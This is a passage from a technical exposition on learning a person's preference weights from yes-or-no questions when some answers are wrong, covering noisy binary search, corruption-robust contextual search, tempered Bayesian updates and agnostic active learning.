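In the director's interview, the first trusted pair consists of her false answer "above 0.5" and her answer "below 1", which is a formality because 1 is the end of the range. After she says "below 0.75", the questioner asks about 0.5 again, and she truthfully answers "below", which contradicts the trusted pair. The questioner discards all four answers, so the mistake has wasted four questions, three of which she answered truthfully. If she had repeated "above 0.5" instead, her last two answers would have become the trusted pair for the interval from 0.5 to 0.75.

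Every discarded group of four answers contains at least one lie, so if at most a share r of all answers are false, at most a share 4r are discarded. The remaining answers form trusted pairs, and each pair halves the interval or, once only one cell is left, tests that cell again. For 1,024 cells and r = 10%, 37 questions are enough. At most three answers can be lies, so at most 12 are discarded. The other 25 or more make at least 12 pairs, and only ten halvings are needed. For the final cell to be wrong, every pair that confirmed it would have to contain a further lie, which would bring the total above three.

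Because the questioner discards four answers for each lie, this version fails when the share r of false answers reaches 1/4. Dhagat and colleagues raise the limit to 1/3 by having the questioner confirm each interval several times before halving it again, so that nearly all the contradictory groups contain three answers. If a fifth of the answers may be false, the questioner confirms each interval five times. Their bound of 8 log N/(1 − 3r)² questions rises steeply near the limit. For 1,024 cells, it rises from 500 at r = 20% to 8,000 at r = 30%, so the search is possible in theory but impractical when 30% of the answers are false and the errors fall in the most damaging places.

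A survey that goes out in waves can't adapt after every answer, but Gupta and colleagues proved that a fixed number of batches is enough to bring the tolerable share of wrong answers within any chosen distance of 1/3, using a constant multiple of the questions. The closer the target is to 1/3, the more batches it takes. Gupta and Zhang show that if the learner can return a shortlist of two candidates instead of one, the tolerable share rises from 1/3 to 3/7. An agency might well accept two possible preference weights for its director if someone can then show her what each one implies.

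### Random mistakes

All these guarantees cover the worst possible arrangement of errors. If each answer is instead wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of questions needed is approximately

log N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy, with logarithms to base 2, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If each answer is wrong with probability p, a perfectly balanced question provides 1 − H(p) bits instead of one. That is 0.53 bits when one answer in ten is wrong. Identifying one of 1,024 cells takes ten bits, so the learner needs 10/0.53, or about 19 questions. Random errors multiply the length of the interview because longer interviews contain more of them, whereas a fixed number of lies only adds to it.

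The formula gives the leading cost for a large N and leaves out the price of being confident in the result. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, give an explicit limit that includes it. To keep the chance of naming the wrong cell below δ, the average number of questions need not exceed

[log N + log(1/δ) + log((1 − p)/p)] / (1 − H(p)).

| Error rate p | Multiplier 1/(1 − H(p)) | Leading cost for 1,024 cells | Average that suffices for 99% confidence |
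|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 36 | 67 |

The procedure behind the last column keeps a probability for every cell, asks about one edge of the cell that contains the median, and stops when the odds on some cell reach 1/δ.

The true cost of confidence is lower than this limit suggests. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact leading terms:

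(1 − δ) log N / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)].

The second term is roughly the number of questions needed to test the two edges of the final cell until the chance of error at each is about δ. For 1,024 cells, p = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the terms are 18.6 and 5.2, which gives about 24 questions, although with so few cells the parts that the formula ignores could add several more. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% adds fewer than three questions, because the learner needs to reach this confidence only once, for the final cell.

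Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer makes the procedure tolerate errors. To reach 99% accuracy overall, each of the ten halving questions has to be right about 99.9% of the time. This requires asking each one nine times, for a total of 90 questions. Moving on once either answer has five votes reduces the average total to about 56.

Repeating questions is still hard to beat without a refined method. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) estimate that one well-known algorithm with a better theoretical growth rate would overtake repetition only when N exceeded 10 to the power of 10^11. Their own Bayesian method beat repetition from about 1,000 items upwards, and at a billion items repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples. For an interview with a few dozen possible outcomes, repeating the important questions may work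 as well as anything more elaborate.

### Conditions that real respondents may not meet

Each guarantee requires a limit on errors that the learner knows in advance, as a number k, a share r or a rate p. The learner can rarely tell when the limit has been exceeded. In the 14-question search that tolerates one lie, 15,360 of the 16,384 possible records are consistent with some cell and at most one false answer. The learner can detect a problem only from the remaining one in 16, so a second false answer will usually lead to a wrong cell without any sign of error. Planning for three lies instead of one adds seven questions by the counting bound, which is worthwhile if the respondent has the patience. Some methods need no limit in advance, but they update differently.

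The learner must also be free to choose its questions. The housing designer can invent a pair of policies to test any threshold, but an agency that can only show its director real proposals may have no pair near 0.44 when the weights make that the next threshold to test. Even an invented pair may be hard to judge, because people make more errors when they are nearly indifferent between two options.

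Gretta and Price replace the fixed error rate with choice probabilities that rise steadily along the range, and the learner only has to find a place where the probability is close to one half. Finding where the director's choices pass from 40% to 60% "above" takes as many questions as a search in which 40% of answers are wrong. Each answer then gives only 0.03 bits, and the multiplier is 34. Raising the stakes in each pair helps more than asking more questions, because the director's choices then switch over a narrower stretch of the range.

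The assumption of independent errors is the most fragile. Every scheme here that repeats a question relies on each answer having a fresh chance of being correct. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which repeating a comparison always returns the same result, right or wrong. Perfect sorting is then impossible, and the best any algorithm can guarantee is that each item ends up within some multiple of log n places of its true position.

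Their search procedure never repeats a comparison. It tests nearby items instead, much as a learner might test 0.49 and 0.51 rather than ask about 0.5 again. It therefore finds only an approximate position, and for a list of 1,024 items the guaranteed margin of error is at best about 14 places either way. On the director's scale that would be an error of 0.014, which is tolerable for most purposes.

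Stand-in questions help only if the errors on neighbouring questions are independent. Someone who has confused the efficiency score with the equity score will misjudge every pair in the same way, and extra questions cannot correct this, just as they cannot correct a consistent lie.

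## Updates that lower weights instead of deleting candidates

Most of the error-tolerant searches described so far still delete candidates, but only after more contrary evidence than a halving search requires. How much more depends on a limit on false answers that the learner must know in advance. A learner can instead avoid deleting candidates by using conservative updates. Two papers on the same problem, from 2020 and 2022, use these two approaches and show the drawbacks of each.

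### Waiting for a safe cut

Computer scientists call the problem *contextual search*. A platform such as Airbnb offers apartments one at a time, each with its own location, cleanliness and other features. The most a customer will pay is a weighted sum of these features, with fixed weights that the platform doesn't know. The platform sets a price and sees only whether the customer books, so each price amounts to a threshold question about the weights. Unlike the designer of the housing interview, the platform can't choose the features. It also can't repeat a question, because the next apartment is different.

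Krishnamurthy and colleagues allow up to C of the answers to be arbitrarily wrong. With a single feature, the learner could ask every question 2C + 1 times. With several features, their learner collects answers before cutting the version space and counts how many answers contradict each candidate. The true weights have at most C contradictions, so they lie in the *protected region*, the set of all candidates with C or fewer. The learner makes a cut only if it removes nothing from this region.

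With two features, one of the questions already asked will eventually provide such a cut, but with three, even an unlimited number of questions may not. The learner then has to cut in a direction that no question tested.

The proof that a safe cut exists rests on two counts. The protected region can have dents and gaps, so the first count concerns the smallest convex shape that contains it. With d features, every point of that shape is a weighted average of at most d + 1 protected candidates. An answer that contradicts the average must contradict at least one of those candidates, so no point in the shape has more than C × (d + 1) contradictions. For the second count, place 2d markers around the centre of the version space, a short step either way along each axis. Every question in this phase passes through the centre, so every answer contradicts at least one marker. After

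2d × C × (d + 1) + 1

answers, some marker must have more than C × (d + 1) contradictions. That marker lies outside the convex shape, and a flat cut can separate it from everything protected.

With no false answers, the formula gives one question per cut. With three features and one false answer it gives 25, and with five features and two false answers it gives 121. The proof guarantees only that each cut removes about 7% of the volume. In total, the number of questions that miss the customer's true value by more than a chosen tolerance ε is at most a constant times

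(d²C + 1) × d × log(d/ε).

If C is unknown, the learner runs about log T versions of the procedure in parallel, where T is the total number of questions, and uses some often and others rarely. A rarely used version receives few of the false answers, so its cuts are more reliable, and the learner also applies them to the versions it uses often. This works, but the bound then multiplies C by d³ and several logarithms. It also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to check every possible set of answers that might be false.

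Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which the learner keeps a single estimate and moves it a small step after each answer. A false answer moves the estimate only one step in the wrong direction, and the total error grows as √T + C. The method tolerates mistakes well, but it learns slowly even when every answer is correct, because √T is 100 for 10,000 questions, while log T is about 13.

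### Multiplying by 3/2 and 1/2

In *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022) found an update that tolerates wrong answers and learns quickly. The learner spreads weight over the candidates and asks about the median, the threshold with half the weight on each side. It then multiplies the weight of every candidate consistent with the answer by 3/2 and the weight of every other candidate by 1/2. Because each side held half the weight, the total stays at 1.

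The housing director's true weight is 0.30, and she again gets the first question wrong by answering "above 0.5". The upper half of the range now holds 75% of the weight and the lower half 25%, so the median moves to 0.67. She truthfully answers "below", and the next median is 0.56. She answers "below" again, which brings the weight of the lower half back above 50%. The fourth question is therefore at 0.44, in the half that deletion would have ruled out after her first answer.

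If she answers everything else truthfully, the remaining thresholds are 0.30, 0.40, 0.33, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.29. After ten answers the median is 0.308, an error of 0.008. The same mistake gave the halving search an error of 0.2. Lowering weights protects against mistakes but is less accurate than halving when she makes none. Ten true answers bring the median to 0.298, an error of 0.002, while a halving search would have put her within 0.001.

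When a question falls very close to the true weight, a true answer raises some of the candidates around the truth and lowers others, so the total weight near the truth might fall. Paes Leme and colleagues therefore ask about the *window median*, the threshold y for which the weight above y + ε/2 equals the weight below y − ε/2. They multiply only the weights of candidates outside the strip from y − ε/2 to y + ε/2.

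Their proof follows one quantity, the weight Φ that lies within ε/2 of the truth. A false answer halves Φ at worst, and this happens at most C times. Suppose the answer is true and the question missed the truth by ε or more. Then the whole neighbourhood of the truth is on the favoured side, and Φ grows by a factor of 3/2. If the answer is true and the question came closer than that, Φ can't fall, because every candidate in the neighbourhood is either on the favoured side or in the unchanged strip. So if L true answers went to questions that missed by ε or more,

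final Φ ≥ initial Φ × (1/2)^C × (3/2)^L.

Since Φ can never exceed 1, taking logarithms to base 2 gives

L ≤ 1.71 × [C + log(1/initial Φ)].

With d features, the logarithm on the right is roughly d log(1/ε). Adding the C false answers bounds the number of misses by O(C + d log(1/ε)). For the director, with ε = 1/1,024, at most 17 questions can miss if all her answers are true, and each false answer raises that limit by at most 2.7.

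C appears in the proof but not in the procedure, so the learner doesn't need to know it. The bound is also the best possible up to a constant factor. Even without errors, d log(1/ε) misses are unavoidable, and if the first C answers are all false, the learner has no true answers to learn from until after those C.

The computation becomes difficult with many features, because T questions can divide a space of d features into about T^d pieces, each with its own weight. With 100 questions and ten features, there can be up to about 10^20 pieces. A second version in the same paper avoids this by changing each candidate's weight in proportion to its distance from the threshold. On a one-feature scale, a candidate half a unit from the threshold gains or loses about 17%, and one a hundredth of a unit away gains or loses about 0.3%.

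The guarantee for this version depends on the total size of the errors rather than their number. The director's false answer about 0.5 counts as 0.2, because it would have been honest if her weight were 0.2 higher. A false answer about 0.301 counts as 0.001. This suits human respondents, who make many small mistakes when they are nearly indifferent. If every error counted equally, those mistakes would use up the error budget.

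### Misses are not the same as questions

The bound appears to contradict the older result of Rivest and colleagues, in which each false answer adds about log log N questions. In this bound, each false answer adds a constant number of questions, and 1/ε corresponds to N.

The constants are part of the explanation. Rivest and colleagues fix the number of lies and let N grow, which makes k log log N small beside log N. A bound with a larger multiple of log N, such as Long's, can therefore cover the extra term. More importantly, the two results count different questions. Rivest and colleagues count every question until the learner can name the right cell, while Paes Leme and colleagues count only the questions that miss the truth by ε or more. Somebody still has to answer the questions that come closer, and the learner can't tell from an answer whether the question was within ε of the truth.

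The learner also can't tell when it has finished. If there is no limit on the number of false answers, any record of answers could have come from a person with a different weight who made enough mistakes. This matters less to a seller who has to post a price for every customer anyway than to an agency that takes up an hour of its director's time and has to stop at some point. The agency could stop once 99% of the weight on the candidates lies in a narrow range, but that percentage is meaningful only if the update reflects how often people answer wrongly.

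Even for sellers, counting misses is not quite the right measure, because a price just below a customer's limit loses a few cents and one just above it loses the sale. A learner that keeps asking about the median posts both kinds of price. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) keeps the 3/2 and 1/2 update for exploring but adds a separate rule for setting the price. In the simplest version, the seller sorts past observations into 2C + 1 separate sets and predicts each new customer's limit from every set. There are at most C false answers and each can spoil only one set, so at least C + 1 predictions are sound. The seller lists the lower ends of the predicted ranges from highest to lowest and posts the one in position C + 1. Even if false answers inflated the C highest, this price is not above the customer's limit.

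The loss is then at most of order Cd + d² log T, so false answers add to the loss instead of multiplying it. But this version needs C as an input, and not knowing C increases the loss here, which it didn't in the search problem. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that a seller who doesn't know C cannot guarantee, with probability 1 − 1/T, a loss of at most a multiple of C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. A seller who has settled on a price of 1/2 must sometimes try a higher one, in case early false answers concealed a true limit of 1. If 1/2 was right, each of these trials loses a sale, whereas checking for old errors does little harm when only accuracy matters, as in the search problem.

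Learners can also keep hard updates and check them as they go. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) does this for valuations that may follow any curve without sudden jumps. The learner divides the scale of a feature into intervals and keeps a range of possible valuations for each. Whenever it splits an interval, it first asks about both ends of the range that the new intervals inherit. If either answer contradicts the range, the learner discards the range and restarts the search.

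Like the backtracking questioner of Dhagat and colleagues, this learner needs no weights, and like the method of Paes Leme and colleagues, it doesn't need the value of C. But each restart can take about log T questions, so with one feature the total loss is of order C log T. Conservative updates achieve C + log T in the simpler case where valuations are weighted sums. Zuo also lets the adversary see each question before deciding whether to falsify the answer. Paes Leme and colleagues make the adversary decide first, although the argument about Φ doesn't depend on that.

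### How much weight to give an answer

Bayes' rule gives the factors 3/2 and 1/2 for a person who answers one question in four wrongly. In general, if the learner assumes an error rate β and a question splits the weight evenly, the update multiplies the weights of the candidates that agree with the answer by 2(1 − β) and the weights of the others by 2β. At β = 0, the factors are 2 and 0, which is the hard update. At β = 1/2, both factors are 1, so the answer doesn't change the weights.

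Here, one bit is a doubling of weight. A right answer adds log(2(1 − β)) bits to the true candidate's weight, and a wrong one removes log(1/(2β)) bits.

| Assumed error rate β | Bits gained from a right answer | Bits lost from a wrong answer | Questions needed, relative to halving, if all answers are right | Right answers needed to undo a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.64 | 1.01 | 5.7 |
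| 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.32 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Each of the 1,024 cells starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so identifying the true cell takes ten bits. A learner that assumes a 10% error rate (β = 0.1) needs about 12 questions if every answer is right, 16 if one is wrong and 23 if three are. With β = 0.25, it needs about 17, 20 and 25. With β = 0.01, it needs only 10 if every answer is right, but 17 if one is wrong and 30 if three are. The counting minimum for a learner that knows the number of wrong answers in advance is 10, 14 and 21. The learner with β = 0.1 comes within about two questions of that minimum in each case without knowing the number.

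These figures somewhat overstate how fast the method learns, because they assume that every question splits the weight exactly in half, which is impossible near the end of an interview. Suppose β = 0.1 and the director's cell already holds 60% of the weight, with 20% on either side. The most even question available tests one edge of her cell and splits the weight 80 to 20. A right answer then adds 0.28 bits instead of 0.85, so the learner takes longer to confirm its leading candidate than the table indicates.

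The right amount of caution depends on how often the person is really wrong. If the true error rate is p and mistakes are independent, the true candidate gains on average

(1 − p) log(2(1 − β)) + p log(2β)

bits per question. Rearranging gives

1 − H(p) − KL(p‖β), where KL(p‖β) = p log(p/β) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − β)).

The first part, 1 − H(p), is the information in a noisy answer, where H(p) is the entropy of random mistakes. The second part, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the assumed error rate is from the true one. It is zero when β = p and positive otherwise. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) proves a lower bound on the number of questions in which 1 − H(p) is the limiting rate of learning, so choosing better questions can't make up for the information lost to a wrong β. The paper's method assumes that the learner knows p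 exactly.

| Assumed error rate β | Mean gain in bits if p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | Gain turns negative above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.32 | −0.34 | −1.00 | p = 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.21 | −0.10 | p = 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.11 | p = 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | p = 0.45 |

If β is set too high, the learner still moves towards the truth, only more slowly, but if it is too low, the learner may move away from it. For example, if the learner assumes an error rate of 1% and the person is wrong more than about 15% of the time, the true candidate loses weight to false ones on average for as long as the questions split the weight evenly, and more questions make this worse. When the designer knows only that the error rate is between 0 and 30%, β = 0.25 is a sensible choice, because the interview is then never more than 1.7 times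 as long as it would have been with the ideal β.

Nowak derives a similar rule differently. He proves that, under the same update, the expected odds against the true candidate never increase, whatever the learner asks, as long as β is at least the true error rate. If β is smaller, any question on which some candidates disagree with the true one raises those expected odds, even where the table shows a positive average gain in bits.

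When β is strictly larger than p, Nowak also bounds the chance of ending with the wrong candidate, and the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. For a true error rate of 10%, it shrinks fastest at β = 0.25 and doesn't shrink at all at β = 0.1, where the average gain in bits is highest. The best values differ because the gain in bits describes a typical interview, while the bound is based on expected odds, which depend heavily on a few unlucky interviews with many early mistakes. In those interviews, a more cautious learner has less to undo. Designers who care most about the worst few respondents should therefore assume a somewhat higher error rate than they expect. However, the bound is a loose forecast of interview length. At its best, it requires about 115 questions to find one of 1,024 cells with 99% confidence, while methods described earlier need fewer than 40 on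 average.

### Tempered posteriors

Statisticians arrived at the same kind of update from a different concern, that the model might be wrong even if every observation was recorded faithfully. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the likelihood in a Bayesian analysis almost never matches exactly how the data arose. In preference elicitation, the likelihood is the response model.

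Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate fits an answer. With a strength η that the analyst chooses, the update becomes

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × loss).

This update is Bayes' rule when η = 1 and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the response model gives to the answer. With a smaller η, that probability is raised to a power below 1, so every answer has less effect on the weights, and the result is called a *tempered posterior*.

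For yes-or-no questions with a constant error rate, tempering the update is equivalent to assuming a higher error rate. A learner that assumes a 1% error rate shifts the odds by 99 to 1 after each answer. With η = 1/2, it shifts them by the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, the same as if it assumed a 9% error rate. With η = 1/4, the shift is about 3.2 to 1, which corresponds to a 24% error rate. The 3/2 and 1/2 rule shifts the odds by 3 to 1, so it is almost the same as the 1% model with η = 1/4.

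Tempering is a separate tool when the model has no single error rate, as with the logistic response model. If the gap in value is 6 and β (here the consistency parameter) is 1, the chance of a wrong choice under that model is 1 in 404. One careless click on such an easy pair then shifts the odds by about 400 to 1 against the person's true values, relative to values that imply an equally large gap in the other direction. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of standard Bayesian inference, which heavily penalises events that are improbable under the model.

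That paper distinguishes between changing the strength η and choosing a more robust loss. With η = 1/2, the careless click shifts the odds by 20 to 1 instead of 400 to 1, but the learner also gives less weight to all the careful answers. A robust loss can limit the effect of surprising answers and leave the others nearly unchanged. For example, the designer could assume that even on the easiest pair, people choose wrongly at least 5% of the time. The click then shifts the odds by about 18 to 1, and answers to close questions count almost as much as before. A robust loss is better for occasional lapses of attention because it doesn't make the interview longer for everyone.

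*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that analysts must calibrate η, the strength of the loss, against the prior, or the resulting weights cannot be interpreted as probabilities. Someone who reports 90% should be willing to bet at nine to one. If η is too small, the learner will report wide uncertainty about a person whose answers were perfectly consistent, and a rule such as "stop at 99%" will keep that person answering long after their preferences are clear.

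Overestimating people's reliability also distorts the learner's plans. At an assumed error rate of 1%, an evenly split question has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, so the learner plans on 11 questions to gain ten bits. If the true rate is 10%, the true candidate gains only 0.32 bits per question, and ten bits take 31 questions, so the learner is only about a third of the way through when its planned questions run out.

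*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) therefore applies the loss-based update to the choice of questions as well. It defines a "Gibbs expected information gain", which scores a possible experiment by how much it is expected to change the loss-based weights instead of the ordinary Bayesian ones. In its experiments, the method did about as well as standard Bayesian design when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Most of these results use weighted score matching, a loss that compares the slopes of probability curves and so suits measurements on a continuous scale. Interviews with yes-or-no answers would need a different loss, so the evidence for preference elicitation is indirect.

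None of these updates can find the right candidate if it was never on the list. If a director cares about fairness between neighbourhoods, which neither the efficiency score nor the equity score measures, there is no true w for the search to find, and it may settle on a poor w. Nowak proposes a safeguard that works for any active method. The learner uses a third of its questions for the active search and draws another third at random, then takes the best candidate from each. It uses the last third for questions where the two candidates predict different answers, and keeps the candidate that makes fewer mistakes.

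On average, the winner's error rate exceeds the better candidate's by at most √(3/n), where n is the total number of questions. This margin is 0.1 with 300 questions and 0.32 with 30. If the active search was working well, the safeguard roughly triples the number of questions, which is a large increase for a ten-question interview but a modest one when the alternative is a thousand questions.

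## How unstable answers and a wrong model of the person shrink the saving

A search can find one of 1,024 cells in ten questions only if some weight fits every answer, or all but a few slips. Often no such weight exists. The housing director may care about fairness between neighbourhoods, which neither score measures, or she may value efficiency more on Monday than on Thursday. The learner can then only look for the weight that best predicts her choices. Active questioning still helps, but it saves far fewer questions, and in some simulations it did worse than asking at random.

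### From an exponential saving to a factor of ten

Suppose the questions come from a large pool of policy pairs. Each candidate's error rate is the share of pairs on which it predicts the wrong answer, and ν is the error rate of the best candidate. The learner must find a candidate with an error rate of at most ν + ε. If the best weights mispredict 10% of the director's choices and ε is 1%, the learner must find weights that mispredict at most 11%. Theorists call this setting *agnostic* because it doesn't require any candidate to predict every answer correctly.

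The number of questions needed also depends on how varied the candidates are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers comes from some candidate. For a single weight, d is 1, since no weight is both below 0.3 and above 0.6. For free weights on ten attributes, d is 10.

With randomly chosen questions, the learner needs about d/ε answers if some candidate fits perfectly and about d/ε² in the worst case, according to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026). Between these cases, the number depends on the best candidate's error rate, ν. After n random questions, the best candidate has contradicted about nν answers, give or take √(nν), and a rival with an error rate of ν + ε has contradicted about nε more. That excess stands out from chance only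 if nε is larger than √(nν), so n must be larger than ν/ε². With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 1,000 questions, after which the best candidate has contradicted about 100 answers, give or take 10, and the rival about 110. Ruling out all the rivals multiplies the number by roughly d, for a total of about dν/ε², or 10,000 questions for ten attributes.

An active learner can skip most of these. Whenever two candidates predict different answers, one of them is wrong, so candidates with error rates of 10% and 11% can differ on at most 21% of the pairs. The other 79% can't show which candidate is better. The active learner therefore needs about

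d log(1/ε) + dν²/ε²

answers. The first term is the cost of getting close to the best candidate, and the second is the cost of telling it apart from its near rivals. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, cite earlier proofs that no method can avoid the second term. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes the same limit in another way: in the worst case, a learner that works through a stream of random questions has to ask for at least a share ν of the answers.

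The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 10, without constant factors.

| Accuracy sought, ε | Perfect fit, active | Perfect fit, random | ν = 0.1, active | ν = 0.1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 100 | 43 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

If some candidate fits perfectly, the advantage of active questioning grows without limit as ε shrinks, from 15-fold at ε = 0.01 to 100-fold at ε = 0.001. If the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time (ν = 0.1), the advantage levels off at about 1/ν, or tenfold. At ε = 0.01, tenfold is not much worse than 15-fold, but the active learner now needs over 1,000 questions instead of 66, which is more than any director will answer.

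Accepting less accuracy avoids most of the extra questions. At ε = 0.1, the imperfect fit adds only about ten. However, the proven guarantees are weaker than the table's figures. Price and Zhou note that the first algorithm for the agnostic setting kept the number of questions in a threshold search logarithmic only when ε was more than 16 times ν, which is impossible if ν is 10%.

### The disagreement coefficient

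The 21% limit applies to two candidates at a time, but the learner faces many rivals at once. Each may differ from the best candidate on a different 21% of the questions, so together they might leave the whole pool in dispute. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures this effect. It is based on the group of candidates that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the questions. The share of questions on which at least two members of this group disagree, divided by r, gives a ratio. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) defines θ(ε) as the largest value of this ratio over all r of at least ε and all choices of the best candidate.

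In the housing director's case, thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the candidates that differ from 0.30 on at most a share r of the questions lie between 0.30 − r and 0.30 + r. They disagree with one another only about thresholds in that range, which is 2r wide, so θ is 2.

The drinker who likes only a narrow band of sweetness is a much harder case. If her band is vanishingly narrow, every other band of width r differs from hers on only about a share r of the questions, but together those bands cover the whole range. The ratio is therefore 1/r, which is 100 for bands that cover a hundredth of the range. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that in the worst case over all pools of questions, the coefficient is 2 for thresholds and infinite for bands. It is also infinite for linear rules with several attributes, so the possible saving in a multi-attribute interview depends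 on which pairs are in the pool.

For years, the best general guarantees multiplied the number of labels an active learner needs by this coefficient, θ. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) quotes one from 2007 that is roughly θ × (dν²/ε² + d log(1/ε)), with further logarithms. In the ten-attribute example, a θ of 10 would cancel the tenfold advantage. In June 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* still summed up earlier work as showing that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than random sampling in the fully agnostic setting.

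Later that year, Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed θ from the leading term. For every set of candidates, the leading term in the number of questions an active learner needs is the one for random sampling multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. Active questioning therefore always helps in this setting, but the saving is a fixed factor instead of an exponential one, and it shrinks as the fit gets worse. At ν = 0.3, the saving is only about threefold.

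The leading term matters most when ε is well below ν. In the ten-attribute example, it overtakes the d log(1/ε) term when ε falls below about 0.05, and by then the learner has asked about 80 questions. Hanneke's theorem is therefore conclusive for large labelling projects but of little use for an interview with a few dozen questions.

### Ten per cent of errors can be harmless or ruinous

If independent random slips affect 10% of answers, a learner needs about 19 questions instead of ten to find one of 1,024 cells. Here ν is also 0.1, yet the exponential saving remains. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy explain the difference with three results that Kääriäinen published in 2006.

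If each answer is wrong independently, with a probability well below one half, active learning needs about as many answers as it would without errors. The best candidate is then right more often than not on every question, so asking any question a few extra times settles its answer.

The saving disappears if some answers are close to coin tosses. Suppose a person picks policy A over policy B with a probability of either 51% or 49%, and the learner has to determine which. This takes on the order of 10,000 answers about that pair, and asking about other pairs doesn't help.

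The saving can also disappear when the answers contain no randomness. For example, two candidates might differ on a vast number of pairs, and a person's fixed rule might agree with the first on 51% of those pairs and with the second on 49%. She would always give the same answer about a given pair, but each answer covers only that pair, so the learner needs many answers to tell which candidate agrees with her more often. A wrong model of a perfectly consistent person can therefore require as many questions as noisy answers would.

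Random sampling has the same problem. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study people or processes that always give the same answer to the same question but follow a rule outside the candidate set. If two candidate rules can differ on an unlimited number of questions, the learner can need on the order of d/ε² answers, the same as for arbitrary noise. If no two candidates differ on more than K questions, the number falls to roughly K^(1/3)/ε for a fixed d, because the learner can memorise individual answers. An agency that chooses among 50 real proposals is in the second, easier case.

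The logistic response model falls between random slips and coin tosses, because its error rate approaches one half as the two options approach equal value. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) analyses noise of this kind, in which near-even answers occur but are rare. If the differences in value are spread evenly around zero, its formula implies that random sampling needs about d/ε^1.5 answers, between the d/ε of a perfect fit and the d/ε² of the worst case. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that active questioning can still need exponentially fewer logistic answers in some problems.

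Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recovered the exponential saving without any assumption about the errors. They let the learner abstain from predicting some answers, and counted each abstention as slightly less than the 0.5 errors a random guess makes on average. For the pair with a 51% or 49% chance, the learner abstains and asks nothing. A threshold search then needs on the order of log²(1/ε) answers. In the housing example, the learner would send the close pairs back to the director, which is sensible anyway.

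If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.5 − p, the bound includes a constant factor of 1/p². This factor is 10,000 at a loss of 0.49, the example Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy use, and 100 at a loss of 0.4. Abstention therefore helps in practice only if its loss is well below that of guessing.

### Questions that favour the wrong candidate

A wrong model can do more than slow the learner down. Price and Zhou give an example with three candidates, which can be restated as predictions about eight pairs of policies.

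| | Starting weight | Pairs 1–4 | Pairs 5–7 | Pair 8 | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 90% | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Candidate 2 | just under 10% | yes | no | no | 8 |
| Candidate 3 | one in a million | no | yes | no | 1 |
| The person's answers | | no | yes | yes | |

Candidate 3 is by far the best, but the learner starts with almost no weight on it. The learner asks about pairs 5 to 8, which seems sensible because the two leading candidates differ only on those pairs. But candidate 1 is always right there and candidate 3 is wrong about pair 8, so these questions make candidate 3 look worse than candidate 1, even though candidate 1 mispredicts half of all the answers.

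Price and Zhou's learner draws its questions at random from the informative ones and eventually recovers. As candidate 2 loses weight, it stops being the main rival, and the learner starts asking about the pairs that separate candidates 1 and 3. With the 3/2 and 1/2 update, candidate 2 takes about 14 questions to fall to candidate 3's weight, so a ten-question interview would end before then.

A learner that always asks the most divisive question would never recover. That question is pair 8, because candidates 2 and 3 both disagree with candidate 1 there. Each "yes" lowers candidates 2 and 3 by the same factor, so pair 8 stays the most divisive and the learner keeps asking it. Drawing at random from a set of good questions avoids this problem, and planning for the worst case is another way to prepare for inconsistent answers.

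### How often people change their answers

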